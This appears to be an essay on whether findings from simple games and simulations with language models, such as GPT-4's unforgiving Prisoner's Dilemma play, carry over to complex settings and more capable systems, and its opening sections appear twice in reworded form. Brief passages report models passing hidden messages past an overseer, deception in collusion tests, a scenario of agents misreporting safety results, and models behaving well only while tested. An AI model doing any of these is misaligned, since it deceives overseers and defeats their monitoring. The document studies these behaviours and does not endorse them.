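# Whether results from simple games and simulations hold for complex environments and more capable models in multi-agent AI research

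## Two inferences from simple experiments

Multi-agent AI researchers study when artificial agents cooperate, compete, bargain, threaten or collude. Much of their evidence comes from toy games, which have few players, few moves and stated payoffs. Most of the rest comes from simulations, which are artificial environments with more states and actions, and often let agents talk freely. Researchers interpret both using game theory, the mathematics of choices whose outcomes depend on what others choose.

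Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025), in *Playing repeated games with large language models*, ran a typical experiment. They let pairs of language models play ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each model received a prompt with the rules, the record of earlier rounds and a request to pick one of two options. The researchers labelled the options J and F, so that no word such as "cooperate" would hint at an answer. After both models had answered, a program added the moves and the points to the record and sent out the next prompt. One option amounts to cooperating and the other to defecting, with these points (the row player's first):

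| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 8, 8 | 0, 10 |
| **Player defects** | 10, 0 | 5, 5 |

The largest of the five models was GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. It began by cooperating but stopped permanently once the other player defected, even if only once. To isolate this pattern, the researchers paired it with a scripted player that defects in round one and cooperates in the other nine rounds. GPT-4 defected in every round after the first. With these payoffs, GPT-4 finishes with 90 points and its partner with 10. If both had cooperated from round two, GPT-4 would have had 72 and its partner 82, so GPT-4's defections raised its own score by 18 points but lowered the pair's combined score by 54.

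This result might support two inferences. One is from the simple game to complex environments, for example, that a purchasing agent built on GPT-4 would permanently drop a supplier after one late delivery. The other is from today's models to more capable ones, for example, that GPT-4's successors would play the same ten rounds just as unforgivingly. Either inference could hold while the other fails. Applying the result to real-world conflict between advanced AI systems requires both, because nobody has built those systems yet and no toy game reproduces the situations they would face.

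Akata and colleagues list the restriction to games with two players and two moves as a limitation. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, has since tested 25 newer models on a set of 38 games, which includes the same ten-round format with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. This provides some evidence for assessing the second inference, to more capable models, but less for the first, to complex environments. Affonso notes that nobody has tested whether the dispositions in these games transfer to natural-language dealings with real stakes. Even within the games, only the 16 mostly cheaper models played each other, while the nine frontier models played scripted strategies, once per pairing.

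### The terms of game theory

The table above is a payoff matrix, which lists what each player gets for every combination of moves. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies from which no player can gain by changing its own strategy alone. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium in a single round of this game, because a player scores more by defecting whether the other player defects (5 points rather than 0) or cooperates (10 rather than 8).

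An outcome is a Pareto optimum if no alternative makes one player better off without making another worse off. Every cell in the table qualifies except mutual defection, where both players get 5 points instead of the 8 they would get by both cooperating. Game theorists call this a social dilemma, a situation in which each player gains by defecting but all do better if all cooperate than if all defect.

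"Good play" is ambiguous when a game's equilibrium differs from its optimum. Akata and colleagues scored each model by the points it earned as a share of the most it could have earned, and GPT-4 came first in the Prisoner's Dilemma family of games with 87 per cent. If the pair's combined points were the measure, GPT-4's refusal to forgive a defection would count as a failure.

In an iterated game, the same players meet repeatedly and can reward or punish each other for earlier rounds. A known last round undermines this. Nothing follows round ten, so each player does better by defecting there. Both players can foresee that, so cooperating in round nine can't change what happens in round ten, and they defect in round nine too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round. By this argument, called backward induction, GPT-4's constant defection was the equilibrium policy. If the players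 don't know which round is the last, cooperation can also be an equilibrium, as long as the continuation probability (the chance after each round that the game goes on) is high enough.

GPT-4 probably did not defect for that reason. In further runs, Akata and colleagues varied the probability of another round, and GPT-4 played as before. It also did not change its play in the last round. Its moves matched the equilibrium of one game without following the reasoning that produces it, so there is little reason to expect them to match the equilibrium of a different game.

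### Agents, capabilities and propensities

In this literature, "agent" refers to two quite different kinds of system. A reinforcement-learning agent learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts itself so that it takes well-rewarded actions more often. Harper, Knight and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement learning produces dominant strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, trained players by reinforcement learning in a broad sense, using evolutionary and particle-swarm search against more than 170 opponents. The trained players won the standard tournaments against that collection, but because they had trained against the same opponents, their wins don't show how well they would do against unfamiliar ones.

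A language-model agent consists of a language model and a program that describes the situation to it in words and turns its answers into actions. The model has already learned from a vast body of human writing and from its developer's later training. In the experiment with GPT-4, the points appeared only in the prompt and did not change the model, so any inclination it brought to the game came from its earlier training. A trained player's actions therefore mostly reflect what its game rewards, while a prompted language model's actions reflect its earlier training and how it interprets the prompt. Findings about one kind of agent do not easily apply to the other. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) reviewed methods by which reinforcement-learning agents induce each other to cooperate, and found no real transfer to language-model agents by early 2025.

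With either kind of agent, researchers separate capability, what a system can do when it tries, from propensity, what it tends to do when several actions are open to it. Akata and colleagues measured both in a game called the Battle of the Sexes. Two players earn points only if they pick the same option, but one prefers the first option (10 points to 7) and the other prefers the second. People often settle on taking turns. GPT-4, facing a scripted partner that alternated, kept choosing its own favourite. When the researchers asked it to predict the partner's next move, it predicted the alternation correctly from round five onwards, so it had the capability to anticipate its partner but not the propensity to act on it. Asking GPT-4 to make the prediction before each choice was enough to get it to take turns.

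### Why researchers extrapolate, and how they check

In simple games, theory gives the equilibrium in advance, so a researcher can see at once when behaviour departs from it. Games also take few resources to run, and Affonso collected 826,990 decisions. The more important reason to use them is that researchers cannot directly study the situations of most concern.

The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation, tries to reduce the risk that advanced AI causes suffering on an astronomical scale, and it concentrates on conflict between powerful AI agents. Taylor's *Measurement Research Agenda* sets out the organisation's plan to look for properties that would make a system more likely to start or escalate such a conflict. These may include a tendency to make large threats, a tendency to punish disproportionately, and spite, which is a preference for frustrating the preferences of others.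 Measuring spite is useful if it helps predict what a system would do in a high-stakes conflict. But Taylor writes that researchers cannot simulate such a conflict faithfully enough to check the prediction, and may never be able to.

By Taylor's own definition, a system has a preference for an outcome if it chooses actions that it believes will bring the outcome about across a wide range of contexts, including contexts unlike its training. GPT-4's refusal to forgive might look vengeful, but ten rounds of J and F cannot establish vengefulness in this sense because a single game is only one context.

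As a substitute for the direct test, Taylor proposes checks that researchers can carry out now. They can measure the same property in several ways and see whether the results correlate. Where the measures disagree, they can ask which one better predicts behaviour in a new context. Taylor says Maxime Riché is running experiments on how training in one context affects behaviour in others. In one, Riché fine-tunes a model to play selfishly in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, which means defecting, and then observes it in settings where self-interest may favour cooperation. In another, he trains a model to play spitefully in simple scenarios and looks for spite elsewhere.

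Another check is to change something small, such as the wording, and see whether the result holds. Akata and colleagues did this for GPT-4's refusal to forgive a single defection. They reordered and relabelled the options and replaced points with dollars or coins, and joint cooperation with the one-time defector stayed at or below 10 per cent in all but two combinations, both with coins. Two cover stories and longer games made no difference either. But when they told GPT-4 that the other player sometimes makes mistakes, it began to cooperate again. I think this result matters more for the first inference, because real dealings often include hints that a partner's lapse was an accident.

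## Two inferences from simple experiments

Multi-agent AI research studies when artificial agents cooperate, compete, bargain, threaten one another or collude. Much of its evidence comes from toy games, which have few players, few moves and stated payoffs. Researchers also use simulations, which have more states and actions and often let agents talk freely. They interpret both using game theory, the mathematics of choices whose outcomes depend on what others choose.

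Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025), in *Playing repeated games with large language models*, ran a typical experiment. They let pairs of language models play ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each model received a prompt with the rules, the record of earlier rounds and a request to pick one of two options. The researchers labelled the options J and F, so that no word such as "cooperate" would hint at an answer. After both models had answered, a program added the moves and the points to the record and sent out the next prompt. One option amounts to cooperating and the other to defecting, with these points (the row player's first):

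| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 8, 8 | 0, 10 |
| Player defects | 10, 0 | 5, 5 |

The largest of the five models was GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. It began by cooperating but stopped permanently once the other player defected. To isolate this pattern, the researchers paired it with a scripted player that defects in round one and cooperates in the other nine. GPT-4 never cooperated again after the first round. With these payoffs, GPT-4 finishes with 90 points and its partner with 10. If both had cooperated from round two, GPT-4 would have had 72 points and its partner 82, so GPT-4's refusal to cooperate raised its own score by 18 points but lowered the pair's total by 54.

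One might infer from this result that GPT-4 would be just as unforgiving in complex environments. For example, a purchasing agent built on it would permanently drop a supplier after one late delivery. One might also infer that GPT-4's more capable successors would play the same ten rounds just as unforgivingly. Either inference could hold while the other fails. Applying the result to conflict between advanced AI systems in the real world requires both, because nobody has built those systems and no toy game reproduces the situations they would face.

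Akata and colleagues list the restriction to games with two players and two moves as a limitation. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, has since tested 25 newer models on the same ten-round format, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, as part of a set of 38 games. This provides some evidence on whether results hold for more capable models, but less on whether they hold in complex environments. Affonso notes that it remains untested whether the dispositions in these games transfer to natural-language dealings with real stakes. Within the games, only the 16 mostly cheaper models played each other, while the nine frontier models played scripted strategies, once per pairing.

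### The terms of game theory

The table above is a payoff matrix, which lists what each player gets for every combination of moves. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies from which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium in a single round of this game. A player scores more by defecting whatever the other player does, getting 5 points instead of 0 against a defector and 10 instead of 8 against a cooperator.

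An outcome is a Pareto optimum if no alternative makes one player better off without making another worse off. Three of the four outcomes in the table qualify. The exception is mutual defection, because both players would get 8 points instead of 5 by cooperating. Game theorists call this a social dilemma because each player gains by defecting, but all do better if all cooperate than if all defect.

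"Good play" is ambiguous when the equilibrium differs from the optimum. Akata and colleagues scored each model by its own points as a share of the most it could have earned, and GPT-4 came first in games of the Prisoner's Dilemma family with 87 per cent. If play is scored by the pair's combined points instead, GPT-4's refusal to forgive a defection counts as a failure.

In an iterated game, the same players meet repeatedly and can reward or punish each other for what they did in earlier rounds. Knowing which round is last undermines this. In a ten-round game, nothing follows round ten, so each player does better by defecting there. Both players can foresee that, so cooperating in round nine can't win cooperation in round ten, and they have reason to defect in round nine too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to round one. Game theorists call this backward induction, and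 by its logic GPT-4's constant defection was the equilibrium policy. If the players don't know which round is last, cooperation can also be an equilibrium, provided that the continuation probability (the chance after each round that the game goes on) is high enough.

But GPT-4 probably did not defect for that reason. It did not adjust its play when Akata and colleagues varied the continuation probability in further runs, nor did it play differently in the last round. Its moves matched the equilibrium of one game but were not based on the reasoning behind it, so there is little reason to expect them to match the equilibrium of a different game.

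### Agents, capabilities and propensities

This literature uses "agent" for two quite different kinds of system. One is the reinforcement-learning agent, which acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts itself so that well-rewarded actions become more frequent. In *Reinforcement learning produces dominant strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Harper, Knight and colleagues (2017) used reinforcement learning in a broad sense, training players by evolutionary and particle-swarm search against more than 170 opponents. The trained players won the standard tournaments against the same opponents they had trained on, so their wins are a poor guide to how they would perform against unfamiliar ones.

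A language-model agent consists of a language model and a program that describes the situation to it in words and turns its answers into actions. The model has already learned from a vast amount of human writing and from its developer's later training. In the experiment with GPT-4, the points were only numbers in the prompt and did not change the model, so they were not the source of any inclination GPT-4 brought to the game. The behavior of a player trained on a game therefore mostly shows what the game rewards, while the behavior of a prompted language model shows the effects of its earlier training and how it interprets the prompt. Findings about one kind of agent do not easily transfer to the other. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) reviewed methods by which reinforcement-learning agents induce each other to cooperate, and saw no real transfer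 to language-model agents by early 2025.

Researchers distinguish capability, what a system can do when it tries, from propensity, what it tends to do when several actions are open to it. Akata and colleagues measured both in a game called the Battle of the Sexes. Two players earn points only if they pick the same option, but each prefers a different one, which gives that player 10 points and the other 7. People often settle on taking turns. GPT-4, facing a scripted partner that alternated, kept choosing its own favourite. When the researchers asked it to predict the partner's next move, it did so correctly from round five onwards, so it had the capability to anticipate the alternation but not the propensity to act on it. When they made GPT-4 predict the partner's move before each choice, it began taking turns.

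### Why researchers extrapolate, and how they check

Researchers use simple games mainly because they cannot directly study the situations that concern them most. Theory also gives a game's equilibrium in advance, so a researcher can see at once when behaviour departs from it. Runs are cheap enough to produce large samples, and Affonso collected 826,990 decisions.

The Center on Long-Term Risk, for example, is a research organisation that tries to reduce the risk of advanced AI causing suffering on an astronomical scale, above all through conflict between powerful AI agents. Taylor's *Measurement Research Agenda* sets out the organisation's plan to look for properties that would make a system more likely to start or escalate such a conflict. Candidate properties include a tendency to make large threats, a tendency to punish disproportionately, and spite, which is a preference for frustrating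 the preferences of others. Researchers would measure spite to predict what a system would do in a high-stakes conflict. But Taylor writes that they cannot simulate such a conflict faithfully enough to check the prediction, and may never be able to.

Under Taylor's definition, a system has a preference for an outcome if, across a wide range of contexts, including contexts unlike its training, it chooses actions that it believes will make the outcome more likely. A single game is only one context, so ten rounds of J and F can't establish that GPT-4 is vengeful in this sense, even though its refusal to forgive might look vengeful.

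Taylor proposes checks that researchers can carry out now in place of the direct test. They can measure the same property in several ways and see whether the results correlate. Where the measures disagree, they can check which one better predicts behaviour in a new context. In experiments that Taylor describes as under way, Maxime Riché fine-tunes a model to play selfishly in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, where selfishness means defecting, and then observes it in settings where self-interest may favour cooperation. In a companion experiment, Riché trains a model to play spitefully in simple scenarios and looks for spite elsewhere.

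Another check is to change something small, such as the wording, and see whether the result holds. Akata and colleagues did this for GPT-4's failure to resume cooperating after a single defection. They reordered and relabelled the options and replaced points with dollars or coins, and joint cooperation with the one-time defector stayed at or below 10 per cent in all but two combinations, both with coins. But when they told GPT-4 that the other player sometimes makes mistakes, it began to cooperate again. This last result matters more for the first inference, because real dealings often include hints that a partner's lapse was an accident.

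For the second inference, Taylor suggests repeating an experiment on available models of different sizes. A steady trend across sizes is some evidence about how a larger model trained the same way would behave. It is weaker evidence about a developer's next release, because developers change their training methods as well as the size.

All these checks cover only the situations and models that researchers can reach. Taylor acknowledges this gap, describing the organisation as "fairly uncertain" that work on contemporary models will yield transferable methods or insights. More advanced systems might also behave well as a means to other ends, which would make the measurements unreliable. A model could do this during tests if it had enough situational awareness, meaning knowledge of what it is and what circumstances it is in. Taylor bases the case for the agenda more on the skills researchers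 would gain than on the findings.

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Model Persona Research Agenda* reports that the organisation has since shifted from evaluating such properties to understanding and steering how they emerge. It again names the organisation's lack of access to future systems as a central uncertainty. The organisation still does some research on games. Its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025) mentions work, unpublished at the time, on whether reinforcement learning on constant-sum games, where one player's gain is another's loss, makes a model spiteful more generally.

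### What existing tests measure

Hammond and colleagues classify multi-agent failures by the agents' goals and by whether cooperation is desirable. Miscoordination is failure among agents that share a goal. In one of their experiments, a model trained on American driving conventions and another trained on Indian ones had to make way for an emergency vehicle. They failed in 31 of 40 simulations, while models without this training failed in 2 of 40. Conflict is any outcome that is not Pareto optimal among agents whose goals partly differ, such as war or an overfished lake. Collusion is unwanted cooperation, such as when pricing algorithms keep prices high at customers' expense.

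Hammond and colleagues think it reasonable to expect miscoordination to become less common as models get better at communicating and at reasoning about others. Conflict and collusion may get worse, because in those cases the agents' own objectives conflict with the outcome that people want. Hammond and colleagues cite an experiment by Motwani and colleagues in which one model had to pass a hidden message to another while an overseer watched. GPT-2 showed no skill at this, GPT-3.5 succeeded 18 per cent of the time and GPT-4 26 per cent. These results show that capability rose on an assigned task, but not whether any of these models would start passing secret messages unasked.

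Existing tests measure miscoordination, the failure that should recede, more often than conflict or collusion. A literature survey written for a university course screened 500 search results and, with a few additions, included 32 papers that evaluate language models in groups. Of these, 26 measure miscoordination, about half measure conflict and 5 measure collusion, with some papers measuring more than one. One person sorted the papers and the search surely missed some work, so the exact figures deserve little weight, but the imbalance is large. The survey also found hardly any tests of the dangers that AI developers plan for. Three papers dealt with persuasion, one with autonomy and one with AI research.

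All five collusion papers use party games. Two use Avalon and one uses Werewolf, in which players on secret teams try to mislead and unmask each other, and the other two use word-guessing games. Players of such games expect deception, and the rules encourage it. A model that lies well in Werewolf can deceive, but its performance is little evidence of whether it would deceive people without being invited to. The survey proposes more realistic replacements, but they have a similar limitation. In one, a research agent and its supervisor test a method for making code safer, and both have a secret goal of misreporting whether the method works. This setting is much closer to real use, but the experimenter still supplies the motive, so the test would again measure whether the models can deceive.

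## How the rules of a game determine its result

How much agents cooperate in an experiment depends on the game as well as the agents. If the players care only about their own points, one can calculate how the game affects cooperation, and a small change in the payoffs can often reverse the result.

The Prisoner's Dilemma has four payoffs. T (temptation) is for defecting against a cooperator, R (reward) is for mutual cooperation, P (punishment) is for mutual defection, and S (the sucker's payoff) is for cooperating with a defector. Any numbers with T > R > P > S produce the dilemma. Researchers usually also require 2R > T + S, so that players can't do better by taking turns exploiting each other. The conventional values, which Affonso also used, are T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0.

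### When retaliation sustains cooperation

Suppose that the game goes on after each round with probability δ, and that the other player follows a strategy called Grim, which cooperates until the first defection and then defects forever. The expected number of rounds is 1 + δ + δ² + ..., or 1/(1 − δ). A player who always cooperates with Grim can therefore expect R/(1 − δ) points in total. A player who defects from the start gets T once and P in every later round, which comes to T + δP/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good when

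R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ), which simplifies to δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With the conventional payoffs, the threshold is 1/2. Below it, even the threat of permanent retaliation is too weak to deter defection, because the game will probably end before the defector loses much.

Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. A player can therefore defect, cooperate once to restore tit-for-tat's cooperation, and then defect again. Over each pair of rounds, this earns T + δS, while steady cooperation earns R + δR. Cooperation with tit-for-tat therefore also requires δ ≥ (T − R)/(R − S) = 2/3. At a continuation probability of 0.6, for example, a player facing tit-for-tat can expect 7.5 points from steady cooperation but 7.8 from alternating. Against Grim, a defector can expect at most 6.5, so the same player would cooperate.

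If T falls from 5 to 3.5 and the other payoffs stay the same, the game is still a Prisoner's Dilemma, but the threshold for Grim falls to 0.5/2.5, or 0.2. Tit-for-tat also sustains cooperation from 0.2 upwards, since alternating between defection and cooperation now earns more than constant cooperation only when the continuation probability is below 1/6. At a continuation probability of 0.3, mutual cooperation is an equilibrium of this game but not of the original one. Two experimenters who tested the same self-interested agents with these two sets of payoffs could therefore report opposite findings about whether the agents cooperate. If the games were open-ended, the threshold for Grim would be 0.4 with the payoffs that Akata and colleagues gave GPT-4 and 0.5 with those that Affonso used.

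People also respond to payoffs. *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* (Rapoport, Seale and Colman, 2015) cites an experiment in which Anatol Rapoport and Albert Chammah had people play seven versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Cooperation ranged from 26.8 to 77.4 per cent across the versions.

### Changing one rule at a time

If both players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma know which round is last, backward induction leads them to defect in every round. Over ten rounds with the conventional payoffs, each then gets 10 points instead of the 30 they would have earned by always cooperating. The same argument applies if they know only the maximum number of rounds. If the game can't go beyond round 1,000, they have reason to defect in that round if they reach it, and therefore also in round 999, and so on back to the first.

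But the argument requires each player to be certain that the other is rational, certain that the other is certain of this, and so on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997, revised 2025) describes a 1982 result by David Kreps and colleagues. If a player thinks the other might be playing tit-for-tat, there are equilibria in which both cooperate until close to the end. According to the same entry, people in long games of fixed length behave much as they do in open-ended ones, except in the final few rounds. But *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* (Dal Bó, 2005) compared the two formats at the same expected length and found significantly more cooperation when the end was uncertain. Its participants played several repeated games in a row, and people may need that much practice before the difference affects how they play.

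Occasional mistakes are especially damaging to tit-for-tat. Suppose two tit-for-tat players are cooperating and one defects by accident. The other copies the defection in the next round, while the first returns to cooperating. They then take turns defecting, and each averages 2.5 points a round. Another mistake may restore cooperation, at 3 points each, or lock both into defection, at 1 point each, until the next mistake. Over a long game the pair spends equal time in all four combinations of moves, so each player averages (T + R + P + S)/4, or 2.25 points, the same as if both had tossed coins. This is true for any error rate above zero and below one half, although the players take longer to reach this average when the rate is lower.

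A player can limit the damage from mistakes by forgiving some defections. Generous tit-for-tat does this at random, but if it forgives too often, stingier strategies can exploit it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives Per Molander's formula for how often to forgive, which is the smaller of 1 − (T − R)/(R − S) and (R − P)/(T − P). With the conventional payoffs this is one third (the entry prints 25 per cent, apparently by mistake). Generosity helps only while mistakes are fairly rare. If half of all moves were mistakes, the other player's moves would be random, and constant defection would be the best reply.

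With more players, the usual model is a public goods game. Each of n players has an endowment E and either keeps it or puts it into a common pool. The experimenter multiplies the pool by m and divides it equally among all n players, so each contributor gets back mE/n from its own contribution. Keeping the endowment yields more whenever m < n, whatever the others do. But if all contribute, each ends up with mE, which is more than E whenever m > 1. The game is therefore a social dilemma when 1 < m < n. If m = 3, for example, four players face a dilemma because each gets back only 0.75 units per unit contributed, but two players do not, because each gets back 1.5.

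Repetition can sustain contributions in the same way as before. With four players, one unit each and m = 2, everyone gets 2 if all contribute and 1 if nobody does, while a lone defector gets 2.5. The threshold for permanent retaliation is therefore 0.5/1.5, or 1/3, and it rises to 4/9 with ten players. This calculation assumes that everyone notices a single defection and that everyone then stops contributing, which also punishes players who contributed. Both assumptions may be unrealistic in a large population. *Cooperation in Large Societies* (Wolitzky, 2022) surveys models of such populations and emphasises that the scope for cooperation depends on who interacts with whom, what they know, and which rewards and punishments are feasible.

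Non-binding communication does not change how self-interested players act in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, because defecting still gives a higher payoff whatever the other player has promised. A binding agreement does change how they act, because it removes the option to defect. Computer programs, unlike people, can also read each other's code before they move, which can allow them to cooperate even in a single round. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a program by the philosopher Peter Danielson that cooperates with copies of itself and with unconditional cooperators, and defects against unconditional defectors.

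The effect of punishment depends on its size and on whether the punisher loses points by imposing it. If every defector automatically loses more than 2 points, cooperating is better whatever the other player does, and the dilemma is gone. If the penalty is between 1 and 2 points, defecting is still better against a cooperator but no longer against a defector. Now suppose that the other player has to impose the penalty and loses points by doing so. In a single encounter this threat isn't credible, because the defection has already happened and punishing it only lowers the punisher's score. If the players will meet again, punishing may be worth the lost points.

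An option to leave can help or hurt cooperation. Suppose either player can call off a round, which gives both 2 points. Mutual defection is then no longer an equilibrium of the single round, because a player who expects the other to defect would rather leave and get 2 than stay and get 1. Staying is worthwhile only with a partner who is likely to cooperate. In experiments by John Orbell and Robyn Dawes, summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people earned more on average when they had this option. Those who intended to cooperate gained from it, while those who intended to defect generally lost.

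In a repeated game, though, the same option protects defectors from retaliation. A player who has defected against Grim can leave every later round and collect 2 points instead of 1. Replacing P with 2 in the threshold formula raises the required continuation probability from 1/2 to 2/3.

### From the Prisoner's Dilemma to Stag Hunt and Chicken

The fine of between 1 and 2 points weakened the temptation to defect and also reordered the payoffs, which turned the game into Chicken. That game is named after the contest in which two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses face. Lowering T below R instead produces Stag Hunt, in which two hunters can catch a stag only together, but each can catch a hare alone.

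| Game | T, R, P, S | Best reply to cooperation | Best reply to defection | Equilibria without randomising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 5, 3, 1, 0 | Defect | Defect | Both defect |
| Stag Hunt | 2, 3, 1, 0 | Cooperate | Defect | Both cooperate, or both defect |
| Chicken | 5, 3, 0, 1 | Defect | Cooperate | One defects and the other cooperates |

Defection is evidence of different things in different games. A self-interested player defects in the Prisoner's Dilemma whatever it expects the other to do. In Stag Hunt it defects only out of distrust, and in Chicken only if it thinks the other is likely enough to give way. Having the players move one after the other helps in Stag Hunt but not in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In Stag Hunt, the first player can safely hunt the stag because the second then does best by joining in. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the second player defects whatever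 the first does, and the first can foresee this.

Laboratory results are hard to apply to an arms race because it is often unclear which game the arms race matches. It is a Prisoner's Dilemma if each side would rather arm alone than have both sides disarm, and a Stag Hunt if each side would rather both disarm. Outsiders often don't know which outcome each side prefers, and the two sides may not know this about each other.

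### Why theory alone rarely predicts the outcome

The threshold calculations show when cooperation can be an equilibrium, but not that it will occur, because constant defection by both players is also an equilibrium at every continuation probability. Repeated games usually have many equilibria. The folk theorem states that if the continuation probability is close enough to 1, an equilibrium can yield any feasible combination of average payoffs that gives each player more than it could secure on its own.

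With the conventional payoffs, a player can always secure 1 point per round by defecting. If one player always cooperates while the other defects every second round, the first averages 1.5 points and the second 4. Both earn more than 1, so the threat of permanent defection can sustain even this unequal arrangement. The same rules and the same rational players can therefore produce a fair arrangement, an unequal one like this, or endless mutual defection.

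*On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) pools data from 15 papers, with 2,415 participants and 157,170 choices under 32 combinations of payoffs and probability of another round. Participants cooperated 14 per cent of the time in the first round of their seventh repeated game when cooperation could not be an equilibrium. When it could, they cooperated 49 per cent of the time, though this rate varied widely with the payoffs.

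Part of the variation comes from the risk of cooperating with someone who defects. The threshold for Grim does not account for this risk because it does not include S. A stricter test is whether Grim is still the better choice if the other player is equally likely to play Grim or to defect throughout. With the conventional payoffs, that requires a continuation probability of 0.6 instead of 0.5. Among treatments that pass the stricter test, cooperation in the seventh game averaged 56 per cent, against 16 per cent in the rest. But Dal Bó and Fréchette found that even some treatments that pass produced little cooperation. Much of what the rules leave open depends on what the players expect of each other.

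### Axelrod's tournaments

Around 1980, the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran two computer tournaments, the best-known attempt to find out how to play well under such rules. For the first, he invited researchers who had studied the Prisoner's Dilemma to submit programs. Each of the 14 entries played 200 rounds against every other entry, a copy of itself, and a program that moved at random. The program with the most total points won. Anatol Rapoport's tit-for-tat, the simplest entry, came first with an average of 504 points per match. Constant mutual cooperation would have earned 600.

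Axelrod then published his analysis and invited entries for a second tournament, which had 63 programs. This time he did not tell the players how long a match would last. Tit-for-tat won again, although all the entrants knew it had won the first tournament. Axelrod attributed its success to being nice (it is never the first to defect), retaliatory, forgiving and easy for the other player to understand. Nice programs had taken the top eight places in the first tournament. One of them, by James Friedman, came seventh. It retaliated permanently after a single defection, much as GPT-4 did in the experiments by Akata and colleagues.

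Tit-for-tat's victory in the first tournament depended on the tournament's design, though many readers took the strategy to be good general advice for dealing with others. Rapoport and colleagues reanalysed the scores by dividing the 15 programs, including the random one, into three groups of five in all 756,756 possible ways, with the group winners meeting in a final. Tit-for-tat won only 11 per cent of these tournaments, while the program that had originally come second won 30 per cent. Tit-for-tat came last when the programs were ranked by the number of opponents they outscored, because it never defects more often than its opponent and so can at best tie a match.

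Tit-for-tat's victory on points came largely from its games against two programs that finished in the middle of the table, Downing's and Graaskamp's. It earned 597 points against each of them. None of the other seven nice programs earned more than 433 against Graaskamp's, and only one earned more than 309 against Downing's. When Rapoport and colleagues let the eight nice programs play only each other, tit-for-tat tied for last place.

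The result of the second tournament holds up better, at least with its original field. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, got the surviving code to run on modern computers and repeated the tournament 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat won 63 per cent of the repeats and a program by Otto Borufsen won 31 per cent, so Axelrod's original run could easily have had a different winner. When the researchers added one to four newer strategies in every possible combination, tit-for-tat still came first in 61 to 85 per cent of cases. The original field suited tit-for-tat because many entrants had designed their programs to cooperate with it, and players cooperated in 75 per cent of moves.

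Tit-for-tat loses this advantage when the field becomes more varied or players make mistakes. Knight and colleagues ran a tournament with 272 strategies, in which the best of the original entries, Borufsen's program, came only 16th. Strategies that Harper and colleagues had trained took most of the top places. In Harper and colleagues' tournament of 176 strategies, tit-for-tat never won in 50,000 repeats. These results are also limited, because people who add strategies to the library used in both tournaments presumably choose ones that do well against those already there.

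A rule change can affect how well a design works, as it did for Borufsen's program. The program plays much like tit-for-tat, but it can break out of alternating defections and recover from mutual defection, and every 25 moves it checks whether the other player seems random or hostile. These additions helped little in the original tournament, where it came third. When Knight and colleagues reversed 1 per cent of all moves at random, it beat tit-for-tat, although several programs that had done less well in the original tournament now did better than both.

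### Strategies that win every match and lose the population

In 2012, William Press and Freeman Dyson found a class of strategies that researchers had missed in decades of work on the iterated prisoner's dilemma. A player using one of these zero-determinant strategies can force a fixed linear relation between the two players' long-run average scores, whatever the other player does. The player needs to remember only the previous round. The strategies are named for a determinant that must equal zero in the derivation.

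In the extortionate version, a player makes sure that its own gain above P is a fixed multiple of the other player's gain. For a multiple of three and the conventional payoffs, one such strategy cooperates with these probabilities:

| What happened in the previous round | Probability of cooperating |
|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 11/13 |
| Only the other player defected | 1/2 |
| Only the extortioner defected | 7/26 |
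| Both defected | 0 |

Against a player who always cooperates, the extortioner cooperates in 7 of every 11 rounds in the long run. It averages about 3.73 points per round, and its victim averages about 1.91. Their gains over P, the 1 point each gets when both defect, are about 2.73 and 0.91, a ratio of three to one. The victim can retaliate by always defecting, but both players then drop to 1 point per round. A victim that cares only about its own points therefore does best to keep cooperating.

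Extortion works only against opponents who adapt to it, and two extortioners who meet end up defecting forever, which weakens extortion's apparent challenge to Axelrod's conclusions. *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything* (Adami and Hintze, 2012) studied populations in which successful strategies spread. It found that zero-determinant strategies, the wider class that Press and Dyson discovered, are unstable in these populations and evolve into less coercive ones unless they can recognise each other. *From extortion to generosity* (Stewart and Plotkin, 2013) showed that extortion fails in evolving populations unless they are very small, and that generous zero-determinant strategies flourish instead.

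However, the rules of a game also include who plays whom, and this can affect whether extortion succeeds even when the payoff matrix stays the same. Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund (2012), in *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, found that extortion has much better prospects if the two players come from separate populations, such as a host species and the organisms living inside it, because extortioners then never have to play each other.

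### What toy games can still establish

I think toy games can still provide evidence about other settings, even though any result might vanish with the next change to the rules. In a toy game, researchers can change one rule and hold the others fixed, which is how we know that noise undermines tit-for-tat and that an exit option weakens retaliation. This isolates a mechanism, which may transfer to a new setting even if the numerical results do not.

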